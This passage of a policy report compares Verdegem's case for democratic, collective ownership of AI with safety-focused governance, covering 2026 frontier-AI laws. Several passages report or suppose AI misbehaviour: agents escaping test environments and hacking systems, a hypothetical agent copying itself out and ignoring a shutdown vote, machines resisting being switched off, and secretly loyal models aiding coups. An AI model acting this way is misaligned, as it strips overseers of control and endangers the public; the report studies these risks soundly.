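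Larger public consultations have had some effect on developers. In August 2025 OpenAI published a study in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers from an AI model. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. It reported that people mostly agreed with the document and that it had changed some passages where they didn't. But OpenAI decided which changes to accept, and the participants had no vote on which models it would build. This consultation falls well short of what Verdegem and Fuchs meant by participation.

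### When the case for collective ownership is strongest

Markus Furendal, a political theorist at Stockholm University, gives the most careful philosophical treatment in *Collective ownership of AI* (2024). He examines whether arguments from justice and from democracy each require a change of ownership.

Developers train models on what generations of people have written, drawn and recorded. Furendal treats this material as a commons that companies have enclosed, and concludes that they owe the public a share of the gains. A government could tax the companies and pay everyone a basic income without owning anything, or it could require the companies to put shares into a citizens' fund. The public might accept the fund more readily than a tax, because people would receive dividends as owners.

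Critics object that data isn't like land, because a company that copies a website leaves it there for others, much as a hydroelectric plant takes energy from a river and lets the water flow on. Furendal replies that the first companies had a uniquely cheap opportunity to collect training data. AI-generated text is now filling the web, and models that learn from it may get worse. The concern about AI-generated text now looks weaker, because developers deliberately train models on it. DeepSeek, for instance, used the output of its R1 model to train smaller ones. The point about cost is stronger, since websites such as the programming forum Stack Overflow now charge AI companies for their text.

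Another objection is that collective ownership would slow innovation. Furendal, like Verdegem, points to the public research behind private products, and argues that a public project on the scale of CERN or the Apollo programme could compete for talent. He adds that a democratic society should be able to choose how fast AI advances. Stanford University's count of notable AI models in 2024, which Rahman cites, gives the critics some support. Companies produced 55 alone, five with universities and one with a government, while governments and universities produced none without a company. But these numbers reflect who had the money, and don't show that a public laboratory with the same budget would do worse.

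The argument from democracy begins with the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Voters already have an indirect say because they elect the politicians who regulate AI companies. Furendal therefore finds the case for collective ownership strongest if AI concentrates so much economic and political power that it threatens the institutions meant to protect justice and democracy. Companies that powerful could weaken any regulation, so it would no longer be a reliable alternative to collective ownership.

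A company that can stop a parliament from regulating it can probably also stop a parliament from taking it over, so the argument for public ownership works best as a reason to act early, before companies have that much power. State ownership could also give a government the same power, which would violate Verdegem's demand that no small group, corporate or governmental, decide the course of AI.

Furendal also warns that some forms of collective ownership would leave out the people who most need a say. Worker cooperatives in the AI industry wouldn't help people who lose their jobs to automation elsewhere. If the US nationalised its AI companies, Americans might gain influence, but most of the world's population would not.

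### Councils and existing projects

Dan McQuillan would give the public a more direct role. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), a chapter in Verdegem's collection, he proposes "people's councils", local assemblies that practise direct democracy, seek consensus and join in federations. He argues that AI sorts people into categories and so reinforces existing inequality. He would spend money on reducing poverty and treating drug abuse instead of paying for a model that predicts which parents will abuse their children.

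A people's council might therefore reject the benefits model altogether and ask for higher payments or simpler rules, which a cooperative set up to run the model would be less likely to do. But McQuillan doesn't set out who could join a council, what would happen when councils disagreed, or how a council could make a government agency comply.

Kostakis, whose work Verdegem used to support common ownership, has since applied the idea to AI. In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) name four foundations for democratic AI: open-source models, public funding, democratic control and social ownership. They are more specific than Verdegem about how governments could help. They want money to go directly to communities that maintain useful tools, and public bodies to favour community-governed projects when they buy AI.

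Their best example is Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in a small town in New Zealand. It wanted an AI model to help revive the Māori language. With the community's consent, it collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in 10 days. It bought chips at half price, trained the model itself with open-source tools and wrote a licence to prevent others from using the data against the community.

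Te Hiku shows that a community can build and control a model that serves its own needs. Its licence is also a practical way to limit the openness of a data commons. But a model for one language needs far less compute than a general-purpose one. Kostakis and Tympas argue that useful AI doesn't require enormous computing power, and cite the YouTuber PewDiePie, who ran a "council" of several AI models that voted on the best answer. He used models that others had trained, though, so his experiment is weak evidence about how much computing power it takes to train one.

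Projects like Te Hiku's seem to be rare. Varon, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2024) searched for groups that could help build alternatives to the largest companies' AI. Their study for the Brazilian feminist organisation Coding Rights, *AI Commons*, identified 234 entities in Africa, the Americas and Europe, including 118 civil society organisations and 57 academic institutions. That total overstates the size of the movement because it includes 15 large technology companies, listed for their influence, and many groups that criticise AI but don't build it. Only 10 of the entities were cooperatives and nine were social movements.

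Varon and colleagues based their survey mostly on what organisations published about themselves online, and they left out Asia-Pacific, where Te Hiku is based. Still, they found a "chasm" between criticising AI and developing alternatives to it. The cooperatives they describe include Salus and MIDATA, which manage health data, and Driver's Seat, which serves rideshare and delivery drivers. They also list The Good Data, which had worked on people's ownership of their browsing data but had already dissolved.

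## Regulation and the comparison with AI safety

Somebody has to decide what an AI model may do, regardless of who owns it. Verdegem says more about why existing rules fall short than about what should replace them.

### Ethics guidelines and public oversight

In the introduction to *AI for Everyone?*, Verdegem reviews the AI principles that governments, companies and professional bodies had published by 2021. He thinks ethics helps people work out what a good society would want from technology, but ethical guidelines are not binding. He warns of "ethics washing", in which a company exaggerates its interest in beneficial AI or advertises its principles while neglecting legal duties such as data protection.

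Verdegem also questions who writes the guidelines. He cites a 2019 survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, which found that most were written in North America, the EU, Japan and a few other countries. He adds that researchers who raise ethical problems inside companies are in a weak position. His example is Timnit Gebru, who studied racial bias in facial recognition. Google dismissed her in December 2020 after she accused it of silencing marginalised voices, though the company said she had resigned.

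In 2019 an EU expert group defined "trustworthy AI" as lawful, ethical and robust. Verdegem finds this definition vague because it doesn't explain what makes a system ethical or robust. He also finds it self-evident, since few people would favour unlawful AI. He considers the group's seven more specific aims, which include human oversight and accountability, more helpful.

He has different objections to the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of more than 100 AI researchers and other experts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, organised the conference. One principle holds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity and not a single state or organisation. Verdegem calls the principles "valid" but says that nobody is clearly responsible for them and that there is no way to enforce them. He also distrusts the backing they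 received from Google, Facebook and Apple, because these companies might steer AI towards their investors' interests.

The principles are close to Verdegem's views, since they include spreading AI's benefits and prosperity to as many people as possible. Their main weakness is the lack of a named enforcer, and his own three principles share it.

In his 2022 article, Verdegem wants AI to be overseen by a regulator, like those that already protect citizens' interests in post, electricity, broadcasting and telecommunications. He doesn't describe the regulator's powers, its penalties or how it would deal with a foreign developer.

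The precedents suggest what AI regulation might contain, though applying them to AI goes beyond his text. The UK's Ofcom can require a telecoms company with significant market power to let competitors use its lines on regulated terms. A similar AI regulator could make Amazon rent computing power to every developer on the terms it gives Anthropic, in which it has invested. The precedents also complicate his case for collective ownership. Parliament created the British telecoms and electricity regulators when it privatised those industries, so regulation can serve to make private ownership acceptable.

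### What the laws of 2026 require

Some governments have since replaced voluntary principles with law. The three American laws have the same basic structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to "frontier" models, which California defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

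| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document models, summarise training data, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California, plus a statement of who owns the company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
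| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws go furthest toward addressing Verdegem's complaint about enforcement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making misleading statements about doing so. Such commitments were once voluntary, but the state's attorney general can now sue developers that break them.

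The fines vary greatly in size. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). At that rate, a $1 million fine would equal about ten minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

Companies still write many of the rules they have to follow. California's law lets each developer define the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and its preamble describes the industry's existing voluntary frameworks as best practice. Illinois adds an outside check, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes it as a compliance audit. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its plan without judging whether the plan was good enough.

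The public gets only a limited view of the risks. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and developers can black out trade secrets in what they publish. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat an incident. California also stops cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves AI regulation for the state government. A single set of rules is easier for companies to follow, but it prevents local assemblies like McQuillan's people's councils from making binding rules.

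The kinds of harm also differ from those that concern Verdegem. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that wrongly refused disability benefits to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside that definition. The EU AI Act, by contrast, treats such a model as high-risk, requires human oversight and makes public agencies assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

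None of the four laws limits who may own a powerful model. New York comes closest to addressing ownership. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a privately held developer to tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to name only holders of 50% or more, so one with many small shareholders may have nobody to name. A regulator could use the information to identify a company's major owners, but the section gives it no power to change them.

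New York has something like the sector regulator Verdegem describes. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, and the large developers will pay its running costs (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

California's law also includes a plan for public compute called CalCompute. The consortium designing it would include three representatives of groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The consortium must report by January 1, 2027, and then dissolves, so these representatives would have no guaranteed role in running the computers. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, whereas the safety duties apply without any public investment. That difference helps explain why governments have moved faster on safety rules than on the public infrastructure Verdegem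 wants.

A chapter in *The age of digital democracy* (2024), published by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, argues that regulation will fall short as long as a handful of companies dominate AI. This is a reasonable concern about rules that deal only with misinformation, the chapter's main example. It is less convincing when applied to requirements to test models and report incidents, which would be useful whoever owned the models.

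### Extinction, control and general AI

In his 2021 introduction, Verdegem lists the end of humanity among the harms that researchers have "observed and/or predicted", alongside discrimination, inequality and unemployment. He attributes this prediction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and neither defends nor disputes it. He then asks for a more nuanced debate about AI's risks and opportunities.

Verdegem focuses on narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks, because these already affect everyday life on a massive scale. General AI would have broad cognitive abilities and might surpass people, but he notes that experts disagree about whether anyone can build it. Medrado and Verdegem also focus on narrow AI in their article on the London workshops. They call the promise of general AI questionable and borrow the writer Meredith Broussard's description of it as "the Hollywood kind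 of AI".

Verdegem takes one idea from AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition of beneficial machines as those whose actions can be expected to achieve human objectives. He uses it to explain his demand that AI benefit everyone. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective may ignore everything its designers forgot to mention. It may also prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Russell's solution is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. If someone reaches for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to make a mistake. Verdegem doesn't discuss this solution.

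Medrado and Verdegem apply Russell's problem of control to recommendation systems. One workshop participant told his mother he would be working at a Harry Styles concert, and later that day TikTok began showing him videos of the singer. Other participants asked whether such systems had too much control over what people say, do and feel.

But TikTok's system probably did what its owner wanted, which was to keep people watching. The participants complained that the company's objective differed from theirs, and new owners might fix that. Russell's problem is harder to fix that way, because it can arise even when the people a machine is meant to serve choose its objective.

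The focus on narrow AI made sense in 2021, when most people encountered AI through search engines and recommendations. It was already dated when the workshop article came out in March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. By late 2026 companies were selling general-purpose agents. OpenAI's Dots, for example, browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026).

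Agents have also made loss of control a practical problem. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg (December 2026).

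General-purpose agents strengthen Verdegem's argument about ownership, because whoever controls a model that can do many jobs has more power than the owner of a system that does one. But a public owner would have to keep its agents under control too, and his texts from 2021 to 2024 don't explain how.

### How the two agendas differ

Safety-focused governance consists of rules and practices meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. Verdegem doesn't compare his programme with it, so the table and the three hard cases are this report's analysis, based on his texts.

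| | Verdegem's programme | Safety-focused governance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | A few organisations decide what AI does and take most of the gains | Someone uses a model to cause a catastrophe, or the model acts against its operators' wishes |
| Who should decide | The people AI affects, through common ownership and public oversight | Mostly developers, regulators and technical experts |
| Instruments | Data commons, public compute, collective ownership | Testing, security, incident reports, limits on release |
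| Test of success | Everyone has a say and shares the benefits | No catastrophe occurs, and people can correct or stop the model |

Suppose a cooperative that runs an AI model for welfare benefits turns it into an agent with access to government databases. The agent copies itself to outside servers and keeps working after the cooperative's board votes to shut it down. The cooperative would have met Verdegem's demand for representation, since caseworkers, claimants and the government all had a say, but it would still have failed at safety.

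Public ownership might free the model from some safety rules. A public laboratory that gives its model away could have too little revenue to count as a large developer under California law. The state's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A public owner may feel less commercial pressure to release a model early, but a government that fears a rival state has other reasons to hurry.

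**A controllable model that serves one company.** Another model does exactly what its owner asks and shuts down on command. The company uses it to work out the highest price each customer will pay, and to lobby against any law that would stop this. Nobody loses control of the model, and no single incident causes a catastrophe. It still fails Verdegem's test, because the customers have no say and the company takes the gains. Better control could leave customers worse off by making the model more useful to the company. A ban on such pricing would protect them without changing who owns the model, but it would pass only if the lobbying failed.

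In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages. The National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models wouldn't help develop new attacks. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

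Taken literally, Verdegem's demand that AI be accessible to everyone would count against these restrictions, but publishing an attack before engineers have replaced the vulnerable systems could harm the people he wants to protect. His demand for representation is easier to defend here, because two companies and an intelligence agency are deciding what happens to findings that affect almost everyone who uses the internet.

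The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, secrecy mainly provides time to repair them, and the companies can't do that alone.

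A commons doesn't have to be open to everybody, as Te Hiku's licence shows. An international body that included independent cryptographers could hold the findings, warn the people who maintain vulnerable systems and decide when to publish. More people would have a say in the decision without the attack becoming public. But governments would have to trust the members with secrets, so membership could never be as broad as Verdegem's principle suggests.

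### Where the agendas meet

Some safety researchers now study concentrated power directly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose influence over society even if no AI system seizes power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that incentive weakens. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to keep workers healthy and educated. Companies could then use their wealth to push for laws that favour further automation.

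This is close to Verdegem's concern, but it also applies to organisations he would approve of. A cooperative that has to compete may replace its members' work with AI just as a company would. The members' shares would still give them an income and a vote, but only while the state protected those rights.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar study a more sudden danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. AI systems could do their work and obey one leader. A developer might also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone but follows one person's orders at the decisive moment. The report recommends rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities.

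Giving several institutions access would partly achieve the radical democratisation Verdegem wants, but the companies would remain privately owned. Shared ownership alone wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty, because a cooperative's board could miss one as easily as a company's shareholders could.

Proposals for an international public laboratory combine parts of both agendas. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that states jointly run the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. It would focus on safety and share the benefits among its members, while others could continue to build narrow systems. Like Verdegem, they would take the most important decisions away from private companies. But whoever controlled the laboratory would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Verdegem's question of who sits on the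 board would therefore also matter for safety.

Safety researchers can reply to Verdegem that wider ownership doesn't make a model controllable. It could slow the response to an emergency if several groups had to agree before anyone acted. A cooperative could avoid this delay by letting any one group order a shutdown and requiring a majority vote to restart the model. Engineers would still have to make sure that the shutdown worked.

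Political economists can reply that safety rules written with the leading companies may entrench those companies. *Coded for privileged access* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complains that developers had their own workshops with the people in charge while experts were drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A government that depends on an industry for jobs and taxes also has a reason to regulate it gently. In announcing SB 53, the Governor of California's office pointed out that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

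The American laws provide little evidence that safety rules keep newcomers out, since their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The AI companies' influence is easier to see in what legislators left out. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo yearly independent audits and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, became law a year later without either requirement.
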